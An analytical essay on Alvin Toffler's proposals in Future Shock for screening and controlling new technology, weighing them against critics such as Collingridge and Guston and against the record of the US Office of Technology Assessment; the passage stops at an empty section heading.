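# Alvin Toffler's proposals for controlling new technology in Future Shock

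## Why Toffler wanted new technology tested before it spread

Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) is a popular work of social science about what happens to people when society changes faster than they can adapt. Toffler (1928–2016) was an American journalist who had worked in a factory and reported on Congress before he began writing about the future. His wife, Heidi Toffler, worked on the book with him, though only his name is on the title page. The book sold more than six million copies in five years, and its title became a common phrase.

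Toffler wrote that he coined "future shock" in 1965, in an article for the magazine *Horizon*, to describe what people suffer from "too much change in too short a time". The critic Neil Postman later said that he and a colleague had used the phrase in a talk in 1963, but he credited Toffler with making a book of it. Toffler based the idea on culture shock, in which a traveller abroad loses the cues that tell him what a yes means or whether a price is fixed. Someone with future shock loses these cues in his own country, so he can't recover them by going home. Toffler called this "a real sickness", though he conceded that no listing of psychological disorders included it.

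Toffler complained that most researchers studied the direction of change and ignored its speed. He believed that speed has effects of its own. When change speeds up, situations last for less time, people have to play more roles and make more choices, and their past experience applies to fewer of the situations they meet. He called the self-reinforcing acceleration of technology and society the "accelerative thrust", and in chapter 19, "Taming Technology", he proposed a plan for controlling it.

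### The case for selective control

The two chapters before chapter 19 of Future Shock propose measures for individuals and schools, including personal routines, crisis counselling and a curriculum that gets children used to thinking ahead. Toffler opens chapter 19 by saying that these are not enough. In his view, however well people pace their lives, society stays on "a runaway treadmill" until it controls the acceleration of change itself. Population growth, urbanisation and the changing balance of young and old all contribute to that acceleration. But he considers technological advance "a critical node in the network of causes", perhaps the one that sets off the rest, so he proposes "the conscious regulation of technological advance" as one powerful strategy against mass future shock.

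His reason for singling out technology lies in an earlier chapter. An innovation, in Toffler's scheme, passes through three stages: somebody has a workable idea, somebody applies it, and it then spreads through society, which he called diffusion. The stages form a loop, because a machine in wide use gives people ideas for further machines. He cited evidence that the loop was tightening. Frank Lynn, who studied twenty major innovations, found that the average time from scientific discovery to useful product had fallen by more than sixty per cent since the start of the century. Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute found that a group of electrical appliances introduced in the United States before 1920 took thirty-four years on average to reach peak production, while a group from 1939 to 1959 took eight. (Some of Young's gap may be an artefact: an appliance that came out in 1955 could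 not, by the late 1960s, have shown a lag of thirty-four years.)

Toffler also argued that the number of possible combinations of machines grows exponentially as machines are added one at a time. The arithmetic is right if any group of two or more counts as a combination. Ten devices can form 1,013 such groups, and eleven can form 2,036. Nearly all of those groups are useless, so the count is an upper limit on what inventors might try and doesn't measure what they achieve.

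Toffler thought halting technological progress would be "not only stupid but immoral". Without technology, infants die for lack of basic medicine and hunger stunts the brain. Most of the world's people, he wrote, still lived figuratively in the twelfth century, and turning back would condemn billions to misery just when they had a chance of escaping it. He thought society needed "not less but more technology", but objected to people applying it "stupidly and selfishly" for quick economic gain. This had left them with pesticides in their food, radioactive waste that nobody knew where to put, and a pace of life that he considered another kind of pollution.

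Toffler also had a political reason for wanting control. An offshore drilling accident had fouled 800 square miles of the Pacific, Boeing was facing public opposition in Seattle to its supersonic airliner, and scientists at MIT and other universities had stopped work for a "research moratorium" to discuss how their research was affecting society. Toffler shared much of the concern about technology but feared where it might lead. He warned of a "future-phobic fascism" that would put scientists in concentration camps, and noted that striking students in Paris had scrawled "death to the technocrats" on a wall. One slogan is weak evidence for such an extreme forecast, but the fear explains his position. He wanted a broad movement in favour of research and technical progress, but "on a selective basis only", so that people who simply hated machines would not take over the protest.

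Toffler thought society needed to select among new technologies, but he could find no one responsible for doing so. "So far as much technology is concerned," he wrote, "no one is in charge". Examiners from the OECD, the organisation of industrialised market economies, had studied American science, and one of them, a former Belgian premier, admitted that they had looked for a science policy that "was not there". Toffler thought a technology policy would have been even harder to find. Radicals blamed a ruling class for controlling society against the interests of the masses. Toffler allowed that they "may have occasional point", but he thought many social ills were "less the consequence of oppressive control than of oppressive lack of control".

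That line seems to conflict with a later passage, in which Toffler observes that every society already screens inventions before putting them to wide use. In the West, private firms separately judged inventions by profit, while central planners in communist countries judged them by their contribution to economic growth and national power. Toffler argued that both systems tended to miss all but the immediate and obvious consequences. The two passages are consistent if "in charge" means responsible for the overall result, since many people made decisions about parts of it.

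Toffler argued that a poor country can live with such a crude filter for a while because it welcomes almost anything that raises output. A rich country has more inventions available than it can adopt, so it has to choose between groups of them, such as whether to build a supersonic airliner or develop artificial hearts. Because such choices shape a whole culture, he considered them political questions and did not want society to delegate them casually to businessmen, scientists, engineers or administrators who were "unaware of the profound consequences of their own actions".

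### Where control would fall

Toffler expected scientists to object, and he answered, "What is at issue is not discovery but diffusion, not invention but application." Under his proposal, researchers could investigate what they liked, but society would control proposals to put the results into general use. He borrowed a comparison from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who had noticed that many liberals accepted government management of the economy but defended laissez-faire in technology, using the same arguments about stifled initiative that an earlier generation had used for laissez-faire in economics.

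Readers have sometimes missed Toffler's distinction between regulating technology and regulating science. Richard Slaughter, in *From future shock to social foresight* (2001), says Toffler called for "the conscious regulation of scientific advance", but the word in *Future Shock* is "technological". Regulating scientific advance would mean supervising laboratory research, which Toffler said he did not want.

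Toffler's own account of innovation, however, makes it hard to restrict the spread of technology without also affecting research. If machines in wide use prompt new ideas, then slowing their spread also slows discovery, because researchers, though still free, would have less to work from. Toffler does not draw this conclusion in the chapter, but his hope of moderating the accelerative thrust by controlling diffusion seems to depend on it.

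### Four questions for any innovation

Before giving an innovation what he called "a clean bill of sale", Toffler wanted society to ask four things about it.

Toffler began with physical side effects. He said anyone proposing a new material, power source or industrial chemical should try to find out how it would alter the ecological balance, including far away and years later. Factory waste dumped into a river can turn up in the ocean thousands of miles away, and the pesticide DDT may not show its effects until years after it is used. He thought this point was already so familiar in 1970 that he hardly needed to argue it.

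The second question concerns long-term effects on social, cultural and psychological life. Toffler wrote that people widely believed the car had changed the shape of cities, shifted home ownership and shopping, altered sexual customs and loosened family ties. Observers also credited the transistor radio with helping to revive Arab nationalism in the Middle East. Toffler was reporting common opinion, and he cited no study that separates the car's effects from those of rising incomes or cheap housing loans. He still insisted that where such effects looked seriously damaging, society "must also be prepared to block the new technology".

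Toffler admitted that nobody can know all the effects of anything, but he proposed two ways to learn more. The first was to try an innovation in a limited area or group, perhaps in volunteer communities that agreed to live with experimental drugs, vehicles and appliances. Companies already tested whether a product worked and would sell, but they almost never checked later how it had affected its users. The second was systematic forecasting, by simulation or by the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates in several rounds and revise them after seeing one another's answers. The trials would work well for a drug but would have worked badly for the car, because its effect on cities came from millions of people owning one, which a volunteer village would not have reproduced.

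His third question was what a technology would do to a society's values, as distinct from its structure. He acknowledged that he had little to go on. He gives no worked example of an invention changing a value, but cites as beginnings a day-long simulation at the University of Pittsburgh in 1967 and research at Harvard, Cornell and Columbia, and proposes a profession of "value impact forecasters". He does not address the problem that if a technology changes what people value, they may judge it a success by standards it gave them. An assessor then has to decide whether the earlier or the later standards count.

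Toffler's last question, which he called "absolutely crucial" and said was almost never investigated, was "What are its accelerative implications?" He wanted to know whether an innovation would help people control the speed and direction of what came after it or set off further processes that nobody controlled. An assessor would apply the three measures Toffler uses throughout the book by asking how the innovation affects transience (how quickly people's ties to things, places and one another turn over), the ratio of novel to familiar situations in their lives, and the number of choices they face. He wrote that the problem had become the whole linked sequence of inventions and the novelty it poured into society, rather than any single invention such as the breeder reactor.

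An ecologist could have written the first question, and a sociologist the second and third. The fourth follows from Toffler's own thesis that rapid change does damage whatever its direction. Unlike the others, it means that a clean, useful and popular technology could still count as a danger because of what it would speed up.

This question is also much the hardest to answer. An assessor would have to foresee later inventions, and anyone who can describe an invention in enough detail to trace its effects has already done much of the work of inventing it. It is also hard to say how much acceleration any one technology causes. In Toffler's own example, the computer made the space programme possible, but only in combination with sensors, communications equipment and power sources. He concedes that there is "no absolute way to measure change", and he sets no level above which acceleration becomes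 too much. The answer might even count against the technologies he most wanted. Computers speed up nearly everything, yet he hoped that OLIVER, a projected computer assistant, would help relieve people of too many decisions.

### Did he mistake the cause?

The fourth question is worth asking only if change is accelerating in general, and the evidence for that is weaker than Toffler suggests. The futurist Andrew Curry, in *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (2020), points out that Toffler switches time frames as it suits him, tracing cities and energy use from 1850 but economic growth from the post-war boom alone. His series on transport speeds runs from camel caravans to space capsules, which are hardly comparable, and passenger aircraft have since stopped getting faster. Toffler admits that change has no absolute measure and relies instead on experts' agreement that it is speeding up,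 an argument Curry finds close to circular. GZERO Media, in *Maybe the future isn't so shocking after all*, argues that he underestimated society's ability to adapt. That criticism weakens his forecasts of mass breakdown more than it weakens chapter 19, because governments adapt partly through controls, such as the United States' 1972 ban on most uses of DDT. The first three questions would be worth asking of a new pesticide or drug even if nothing were speeding up.

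Other critics accept that the distress is real but dispute Toffler's explanation of it. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, argued in his Slate essay *The Muddled Legacy of Alvin Toffler* (2016) that future shock may be real but is not simply the result of technology acting on society. Society also acts on technology, he argued, and people make the decisions at every stage, from conception and design to manufacture and deployment. On Guston's reading, Toffler's model "has room for only one direction of influence".

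That description fits the book's early chapters, where technology is a "great, growling engine" that "feeds on itself", but it goes too far for chapter 19. Toffler says there that a society's values and institutions influence both what people invent and how fast they apply it, and the profit and power filters he describes are ways that society shapes technology. Guston is more convincing about timing. If people settle much of a technology's character while designing it, then asking the four questions about a finished invention is late. Guston's alternative, "anticipatory governance", starts earlier. It places social scientists and ethicists in laboratories during the research and brings ordinary citizens into informed discussion of plausible futures.

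Guston also argues that Toffler trusted prediction too much. Toffler disowned prediction in his introduction, leaving it to "television oracles and newspaper astrologers", and his trial communities were a way to learn without it. But trials can answer only part of the second and third questions and none of the fourth. Toffler relied on forecasters for the rest, and he did not give enough reasons for his hope about their new tools.

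Slaughter, who works in futures studies, the field Toffler helped to popularise, argues that Toffler blamed "technology" for rapid change when he should have blamed the bodies with the power to develop, market and apply it. In Slaughter's view, this obscured who was responsible, though he doubts that Toffler intended it, and left shocked individuals with most of the burden of responding. The claim about individuals is hard to reconcile with Toffler's chapter, which begins by saying that individual responses are not enough. Toffler does consider the decision-makers too, noting that the decisions to launch household detergents, which had made water harder to purify all over the United States, were "privately taken" while taxpayers and consumers bore the costs.

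I think Slaughter is right that Toffler leaves out the decision-makers' motives. Toffler says who decides and that their criteria are too narrow, but he mostly treats the narrowness as a lack of foresight. The detergent makers may have foreseen the trouble. Other people were going to bear the consequences, and better questions alone would not have changed that.

### What he thought in 1980

Ten years later, Toffler explained in *The Third Wave* (1980) that *Future Shock* had stressed the costs of change, and that the new book gave equal importance to "the costs of not changing certain things rapidly enough". He was now more interested in where change was heading than in its speed.

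Toffler still wanted to control technology when he wrote, soon after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, about how it should be judged. He repeated that economic gain and military strength were inadequate tests, and said new technologies would have to pass "far stiffer tests", including ecological and social ones. He put together a programme from the manifestos and petitions of people he called "techno-rebels", many of them scientists and engineers, who wanted all new technologies screened in advance and the dangerous ones redesigned or blocked. He endorsed this programme as a basis for "humanizing the technological thrust". On genetic engineering, he still distinguished between discovery and use: "We cannot undiscover what we know. We can only fight to control its application".

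Toffler's stiffer tests leave out acceleration, which had been the crucial question in 1970. He also now explained why people defended the old approach, which he had not done in his earlier chapter. Many of them, he wrote, had "vested interests in the irresponsible application of technology", and heavy industry had looked efficient partly because both corporations and socialist enterprises had passed the costs of pollution and unemployment on to everyone else.

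## The ombudsman, review before release and the power to delay

Toffler's four questions are of little use unless somebody has the job of asking them and the power to act on the answers, and in 1970 nobody had that job. O. M. Solandt, chairman of the Science Council of Canada, complained that society relied on alert individuals to spot a danger and form pressure groups to correct the mistake. Toffler quoted him with approval and proposed permanent institutions instead, "a machinery for screening machines", which public agencies would run together with the companies and laboratories that produced the inventions. He described this machinery in about six pages, mostly in terms of what it "might" or "could" do.

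### Complaints after the harm

The office of ombudsman, an official who looks into citizens' complaints against the government, began in Sweden. Toffler's technology ombudsman would be a public agency that received, investigated and acted on complaints about irresponsible uses of technology by companies as well as government bodies. It could draw press attention to an offender, and it could start damage suits, which he hoped would deter others.

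Toffler's example is household detergents, which had polluted water and left taxpayers and consumers to pay for it. Because the manufacturers didn't pay that cost, they could profit from a detergent even if it cost the public more than it was worth. Few households would have lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer. Toffler doesn't make this argument, but it is a good reason to have an agency that can sue for all of them at once.

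Toffler doesn't insist that the manufacturer should pay. With air pollution, he allows that it might be sensible for the public to bear the cost of cleaning up as "a form of social overhead", but he considers it vital that everyone know who was responsible. This leaves the damage suits without a clear basis, because a court can't award damages until the law assigns the cost to someone. The court would also have to divide the blame among rival manufacturers whose products mix in the same river. Toffler doesn't say who would appoint the ombudsman, whether it could demand a company's records, or who would receive the damages. Publicity raises fewer of these problems, so the agency could have started with that alone, at least against companies that cared about their reputation.

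### Review before release

An ombudsman can act only once there is something to complain about, so Toffler added an "environmental screen", a set of public and private arrangements for reviewing major technologies before release. His "environment" includes society, so reviewers would consider family life and the layout of cities as well as rivers. He also wanted public incentives for safe and desirable technology but didn't say what they would be.

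Toffler proposed that review start inside corporations, which would set up "consequence analysis staffs" to study the likely effects of their own innovations. In some cases a company might have to try an innovation in a pilot area and publish a report on its impact before selling it more widely. Some of these trials could take place in the volunteer communities he had suggested for testing drugs and appliances. He left much of the work to industry because he preferred self-policing wherever it worked. "The less centralized the controls the better," he wrote. But he thought that self-policing often failed, and that the public should then step in.

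Toffler gives no test for deciding when self-policing has failed, and failure would be hard to detect. A company's analysts are paid by the business that wants to sell the product, and they know more about the product than anyone outside. The public report would help most, because other scientists could check it if the company had to publish its data along with its conclusions.

Toffler proposed an outside check on social effects. A company might submit a new technology "for clearance" to panels of psychologists, sociologists, economists and political scientists, who would estimate how strong its social impact would be at different times. The clearance he describes is milder than a veto. If a panel expected serious disruption or uncontrolled acceleration, its findings would go into a "social cost-benefit accounting procedure" to be weighed against the benefits, though he doesn't say who would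 weigh them.

Accounting of this kind needs a common measure, but some harms, such as weakened family ties, have no market price. In chapter 20 Toffler complained that governments followed prices and productivity almost daily but had no comparable "social indicators" to show whether people were more alienated or schools more effective. He described with approval a proposal for a Council of Social Advisers, which would report to the President every year on the quality of life, and he called a good set of indicators an absolute precondition for the kind of planning he wanted. The cost-benefit procedure in chapter 19 therefore relied on figures that, by his own account, nobody was yet collecting.

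### Repair money and the power to delay

Toffler suggested that if an innovation carried undue risk, the organisation responsible might have to set aside money in advance to repair any damage. He also suggested a "technological insurance pool", to which organisations that spread innovations would pay premiums.

A repair fund sets aside an organisation's money for damage from its own project, and the public is still exposed if the damage costs more than the fund holds. A pool can cover a rare and very large loss because many organisations contribute to it. But if they all pay the same premium, the careful ones subsidise the reckless ones. Insurers usually avoid this by charging according to risk. If an innovation had one chance in a hundred of causing $50 million of damage, the premium would be $500,000 before expenses. But a new technology has no record of claims from which to estimate that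 chance. Toffler doesn't say how the pool would set its premiums or how long after release a victim could still claim.

Toffler would give the strongest powers to a "technological appraisal agency". Congressman Emilio Daddario had already proposed a federal assessment board, and Toffler thought the form of such a body was debatable but the need for it was "beyond dispute". For some high-impact innovations, he wrote, the agency might seek restraining legislation or obtain a court injunction to force a delay until "full public discussion and study" was complete. Other innovations could go ahead if someone had first taken ample steps to offset the harm.

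The agency could not ban anything by itself, since a legislature would have to pass the law and a judge would have to grant the injunction. That gives inventors some protection against an overcautious agency. But Toffler offers the judge no standard to apply and sets no deadline for the study. Opponents of a technology could always ask for more discussion, and a small company might run out of money before the discussion ended.

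He also wanted reviewers to consider technologies together, looking at how they would affect one another, how far apart in time they would arrive and how fast each would spread. He hoped this would control the pace of change as well as its direction. A possible tool was cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon was developing at the Institute for the Future, a research centre in Connecticut, to trace how one innovation would affect another. The method involves much guesswork. For ten innovations, experts would have to make up to ninety judgements about how each affects the others, before considering any of them in combination.

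### Aswan and Brazil

Toffler offers one principle for stopping a project altogether. If an intervention in nature is "too big and sudden" for anyone to monitor its effects and possibly correct them, it should not take place.

He illustrated this with two projects. Some people had warned that the Aswan Dam might one day harm Egyptian agriculture rather than help it, by making the land on both banks of the Nile salty. Toffler agreed that this could be disastrous, but because it would happen gradually, he presumed that people could watch for it and prevent it. The other project, described in *Fortune* magazine in 1967, was a plan to flood the interior of Brazil and create an inland ocean as big as East and West Germany combined. He thought its ecological effects would be immediate and impossible to estimate. He would have forbidden it until adequate monitoring and emergency measures were in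 place.

Reviewers can apply this rule without predicting what would go wrong in Brazil, as long as they know that nobody could respond in time. That makes it easier to use than cost-benefit accounting when they know very little, and it gives a project's sponsors a reason to work out how they would cope with trouble.

The Aswan case is less reassuring than Toffler makes it sound. He treats slow damage as safer because it leaves time to act, but during that time people also come to rely on whatever is causing the damage. By the time salt is found building up in the fields, farms and cities depend on the dam for water and electricity, and somebody still has to pay for drainage to remove the salt.

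### Early ignorance and late entrenchment

The British scholar David Collingridge generalised this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". Later writers call this the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol, and now that these effects are obvious, the changes are hard to make.

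Toffler proposed one institution for each side of Collingridge's dilemma, and each has the weakness Collingridge would predict. Reviewers working before release would know too little. The ombudsman would know more, but complaints about detergents would arrive only after manufacturers had built their factories and households had bought their machines.

The injunction also could not reveal effects that appear only when a great many people use a technology, because researchers would have nothing to observe before its release. A delay is useful when researchers can learn what they need without a release, as when toxicologists test a chemical on animals. Limited trials are Toffler's best reply, because they provide some experience while the technology is still easy to change, though they too would miss effects that depend on mass use. The repair funds would help later, since the money would already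 be there when the damage appeared. They would do less about entrenchment, because no such fund could rebuild a city that had grown up around the car.

Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer decisions that let people discover a mistake quickly and correct it at little cost. This is close to Toffler's rule of ten years earlier, but Toffler does not appear to have influenced it. Croy connects Collingridge's view of decisions to the philosopher Karl Popper. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), stress Collingridge's debt to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who favoured making policy in small steps.

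Collingridge also applied the idea more strictly. Genus and Stirling list the features that he thought made a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, the American space shuttle and large irrigation schemes in developing countries. A giant dam has all four features, so his test would count against Aswan, which Toffler's rule allows. Collingridge's version is better here because he considered how hard the project itself would be to change, while Toffler mainly considered how fast the harm would arrive.

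It still requires prediction, however. Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. He concludes that prediction is a matter of degree. For example, the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

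### How much forecasting the scheme needs

Guston is more pessimistic, and calls prediction across complex social and technical systems "illusory". In his examples from Greek myth, the powerful ignored Cassandra's perfect prophecies, and the prophecy in the Oedipus story set off the events it foretold. He prefers citizens' discussions that explore plausible scenarios without estimating how probable each one is. He and his colleagues have run these discussions with large groups, including some for NASA about space missions.

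Toffler had already conceded part of this in chapter 20, where he wrote that forecasts change what they describe and may fulfil or defeat themselves, and that forecasts of the distant future rest on informed guesswork. He defended forecasting by citing the sociologist William Ogburn, who held that estimates can be more or less accurate and that a rough idea of the future is better than none. Toffler added that even a badly wrong forecast makes people identify what matters and examine the alternatives. That argument would support scenarios equally well, so Toffler's position is closer to Guston's than Guston suggests.

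A rough forecast can justify some of Toffler's measures, such as a pilot trial or closer monitoring of a product already on sale. It is a poor basis for setting an insurance premium, and a worse one for asking a judge to keep a product off the market. Guston's objection therefore matters more for the stronger powers.

How well governments can regulate a technology after its release also depends on the kind of harm it causes. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of regulation and finds that the Collingridge dilemma is real but less of an obstacle than it sounds. Governments have done fairly well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar physical ways, because "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". They let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before acting on exhaust, but they did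 catch up. The article warns that catching up works only if the environment can tolerate the delay.

Civil nuclear power was Collingridge's strongest case, and the article counts it as a success too. It puts projected radiation deaths at zero for Three Mile Island and about 4,000 for Chernobyl, the one accident it treats as a catastrophe. It gives much of the credit to backup safety systems and to the small number of plants, all run by technically competent organisations. The article says that risks that depend on how people and institutions respond to an innovation have been much harder to manage, and that formal technology assessment has rarely guided decisions in advance.

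This record is encouraging for predicting what a detergent will do to a river, but discouraging for Toffler's panels of behavioural scientists, whose whole task would be to forecast social responses. The objection about prediction still applies to those panels and to any injunction that relied on their estimates.

### Who would do the judging

In *False Prophets*, written for the New Zealand student newspaper *Salient*, Terry McDavitt (1973) doubted that experts should be in charge of taming technology at all. He complained that Toffler wanted to give the job to the sort of people who had caused the trouble, which was "like handing over the revival of the Catholic Church to the Cardinals". He added that experts measure what is easy to count, so their reports on the quality of life would leave out instinct and emotion. He also predicted that only people with doctorates would get into Toffler's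 institutes.

The last charge is unfair, because in chapter 20 Toffler invites dancers, parking-lot attendants and subway conductors to imagine the future of their cities. But those groups would only suggest ideas. In chapter 19, a company's own employees carry out the first review, and only social scientists sit on the clearance panels.

Collingridge shared some of McDavitt's suspicion. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought that scientific experts tended to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commissioned their work. He was also concerned that a few experts could dominate a field. In the 1930s the findings of Kehoe, a leading authority on lead in the environment, came to determine the limit for safe exposure, which was wrong. A clearance panel would have repeated his mistake if it had deferred to him.

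Toffler's reply would be the "social future assemblies" of chapter 20, where he attacks planning by technical experts as "essentially undemocratic". He wanted towns, neighbourhoods and nations to hold meetings on what kind of future people preferred. Members would serve for a few days or weeks, like jurors, and then be replaced. They would represent industries, unions, churches, women, students and ethnic groups as well as geographic areas. Technical staff would tell them what different goals would cost, and telephone and television links would let many more people join in. He cited a televised game from 1969, in which 50,000 high-school students in three cities followed a simulated war in the Congo and could telephone advice to the main players.

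These assemblies would set broad goals, but Toffler intended them to be advisory, so elected politicians could ignore them. He gives them no part in reviewing particular technologies and no right to ask for an injunction. Citizens could take part in the review process only through the "full public discussion" required before an injunction ended, and he doesn't say how that discussion would work.

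Toffler could have connected the two chapters. Guston is right to complain that the values people express in town halls are not data that a predictive model can use, but a cost-benefit procedure needs values as well as predictions. A panel might estimate how far a new technology would scatter families, and an assembly could then decide how much that mattered. Toffler never makes this connection, so McDavitt's objection still applies to the review process as Toffler described it.

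McDavitt also dismissed the assemblies and mocked the idea that a network could "wire" people into the system. Toffler admitted there was no sure way to give everyone equal representation or to find out what the poor and inarticulate wanted, but he trusted that people would find one once they saw the need. Collingridge did not solve this problem either. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to identify the people a technology would affect, or how to ensure they had any influence.

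Toffler wrote that his proposals were "fraught with explosive social consequences" and needed careful assessment. He said there might be far better ways to achieve the same ends, but he thought it was too late to wait for them. His own rule about correctable effects suggests starting with an ombudsman that relied on publicity, because a government could easily close it if it turned out badly. A mistaken injunction against a useful drug would be harder to put right, because some of the patients who needed it might die during the delay.

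## What Congress built: advice without power to block

The public body that came closest to Toffler's appraisal agency was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress from 1974 to 1995. Congress passed the law creating the office in 1972, two years after *Future Shock* came out, but the idea was older than the book. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired a House subcommittee that began hearings in October 1963 on what scientific advice Congress needed. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, a guide for members of Congress (Hahn and Chalk, 1972), traces the term "technology assessment" to a report the subcommittee published in October 1966. Daddario introduced his first bill, for a Technology Assessment Board, in March 1967 and a fuller one, H.R. 17046, in April 1970.

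Toffler, who cited Daddario's proposal, was therefore endorsing somebody else's idea. Nobody is known to have credited *Future Shock* with helping the bill in a speech or testimony, though it might have helped, since it was selling in huge numbers while the bill was stuck in Congress. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle 1995), a detailed history of the office, never mentions Toffler. A wave of popular support is unlikely, because technology assessment had received "astonishingly little publicity outside the technical press", according to a review of the new law in the magazine *Resources*.

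### The case for advice alone

Daddario's colleagues were voting on space, weapons and energy programmes that few of them understood, and most of the experts worked for the President. This problem had little to do with future shock. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said in 1963 that members had to take "a great deal on faith". Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it.

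Congress already had the power to stop many technologies because it paid for them. Hahn and Chalk describe its control of the budget as "powerful but relatively unselective". In 1971 Congress ended the American supersonic airliner by refusing to fund it, without a court injunction. If members lacked only knowledge, an independent adviser would be enough, and no official would need authority over inventors. The decisions would also stay with people voters could remove. Toffler should have liked that, since he thought these choices too political to leave to experts.

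An adviser could also encourage useful inventions. *Resources* pointed out that firms may neglect a desirable technology because no single producer can keep the profits for long.

The argument is weaker for products that companies develop with their own money. A company could launch a household detergent without a vote in Congress. Congress could still ban the detergent, but it might already be widely used by then.

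### Ruff's objection and Daddario's reply

Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, told Daddario's subcommittee in 1970 that technology assessment might be useless, harmful or impossible. He argued that human societies were so complex that no committee could determine the direct and indirect effects of technology, "even in the past". Pollution had no market, and he wanted Congress to create one "by making each polluter pay a fee".

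If a pound of some chemical does fifty cents' worth of damage to a river, a fee of fifty cents a pound gives a factory a reason to remove the chemical wherever it can do so for less. The government doesn't have to approve the factory's equipment or forecast its next invention. This would have dealt with detergents more neatly than Toffler's damage suits, because each manufacturer would pay for its own output and no court would have to divide the blame. But setting the fee requires tracing what the chemical does. If Ruff was right that nobody can trace effects even in hindsight, nobody could set his fee properly either. Fees also suit only harms that an inspector can measure, so a government could charge for exhaust fumes but not for the car's part in families moving apart.

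Daddario had partly answered the point about prediction in 1967 by limiting assessment to consequences that analysts could predict "with a useful degree of probability". At the hearing he focused on Ruff's suspicion that assessment would mean regulation. He said Ruff was treating assessment "as another form of rule and regulation", which the committee did not intend, and that the committee had no plan to "regulate every gadget that comes down".

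Many in industry shared the suspicion. Opponents of government interference punned on "technology assessment", calling it "technology arrestment" and "technology harassment". Kunkle quotes Leon Green of Lockheed and William Baker of Bell Laboratories among the critics, some of whom thought assessment could subvert democracy.

They had some reason to worry, because when Daddario introduced H.R. 17046, he said the country had to learn "how and when not to apply" technology, which is close to Toffler's call for selection. Kunkle concludes that Daddario had wanted from the start to moderate or direct technological change, and that he and his allies began stressing independent information because they were wary of seeming to propose regulation. By December 1972 Hahn and Chalk were assuring members that assessment was "not a mechanism to halt or slow the development of technology".

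### Who controlled the office

The bill reached the House floor in February 1972. Daddario had left Congress to run unsuccessfully for governor, and John Davis of Georgia had taken over. Some members thought the office was a waste of money, and others feared it would weaken their own authority. When Delbert Latta of Ohio objected to the phrase "policymaking body", Davis immediately agreed that it was a poor choice of words.

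Jack Brooks of Texas thought the President would control the office because, by his count, the President would choose or influence seven of the eleven planned board members. The House voted 29 to 19 for his amendment, which limited the board to members of Congress, and then passed the bill by 256 to 118. Kunkle believes the bill would have failed if its supporters had not presented it as a source of advice Congress could use against the executive branch.

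Brooks's amendment also removed the public from the board. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Public Participation and Technology Assessment* reports that public members had all five seats in the 1967 bill, seven of thirteen in early 1970, four of eleven in 1971 and none in the final law. The National Academy of Sciences had suggested "public intervenors" to speak for people with no organised voice. Congress instead created an advisory council with ten members from outside government, which could review the office's work only when the board asked it to.

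Under *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, the board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, and a director who had no vote. A committee chairman could request a study for himself, for the committee's senior minority member, or for a majority of its members. The board could also start one, and so could the director after consulting the board, but companies, scientists and ordinary citizens could not.

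Hahn and Chalk expected the staff to rank the requests, define the question and hire a contractor. The staff would then monitor the contractor's work, evaluate the results and send the committee a summary. The office could demand information from executive agencies, and the board could subpoena witnesses and documents, but the Act barred the office from running its own laboratories. The Act did not forbid recommendations, though the board could make one only if a majority of its members agreed. In practice the office set out options and left the choice to Congress.

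### From a request to a law

Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, proposed the first study in early 1974. Drug manufacturers and government experts had given his health subcommittee contradictory testimony about generic drugs, and he wanted an independent answer. The board had planned to consult the advisory council before approving any study, but the council was not due to meet for another month. Senator Ernest Hollings said, "It's ridiculous," and Daddario, now the office's director, agreed to go ahead without the council. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975. Kunkle attributes his resignation to the board's sidelining of the council.

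A later study bears more directly on whether advice could lead to control. In 1983 the office reviewed the research on polygraph (lie detector) tests for the House Committee on Government Operations, which Brooks chaired. It found some evidence that the tests helped in investigating particular crimes, but very little that they worked for screening employees. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them for screening, though it exempted government employers. The case is a fair example of how the system could work, with the office evaluating the evidence and elected politicians imposing the ban, although the order of events doesn't prove that the study caused the law. Employers could go on testing people during the five years between the study and the law.

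### How it compares with Toffler's scheme

| Toffler's proposal | The office's position |
|---|---|
| An ombudsman who takes complaints from the public | Took requests only from within Congress |
| Publicity and damage suits against offenders | Could publish its studies but could not sue |
| Companies study their products and try them in pilot areas | Had no power to require either |
| Panels estimate social effects | Studied social and political effects as well as physical ones |
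| Repair funds and an insurance pool | Administered neither |
| An agency that seeks injunctions or restraining laws | Could not seek an injunction, though a committee could use its findings to write a law |
| Reviewers consider technologies together | Could compare alternatives, but critics said it missed interactions |

The office therefore did much of what Toffler wanted from his social scientists but almost nothing he wanted from his ombudsman or appraisal agency. Even publicity, the mildest sanction he proposed, depended partly on the board. Resources noted that Congress had deleted a clause requiring the office to publish everything, and the Act let the board withhold findings exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.

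The office also seems to have neglected the question Toffler considered crucial, which was what an innovation would speed up. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a Congressional Research Service report, summarises a critique that Richard Sclove wrote for the Wilson Center. Sclove complained that the office had not explained when one technology might set off a cascade of others, or what might happen when seemingly unrelated technologies interacted. The office's structure gave its staff little reason to take up such questions, because a committee chairman usually wanted help with a particular bill.

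### Slowness, bias and duplication

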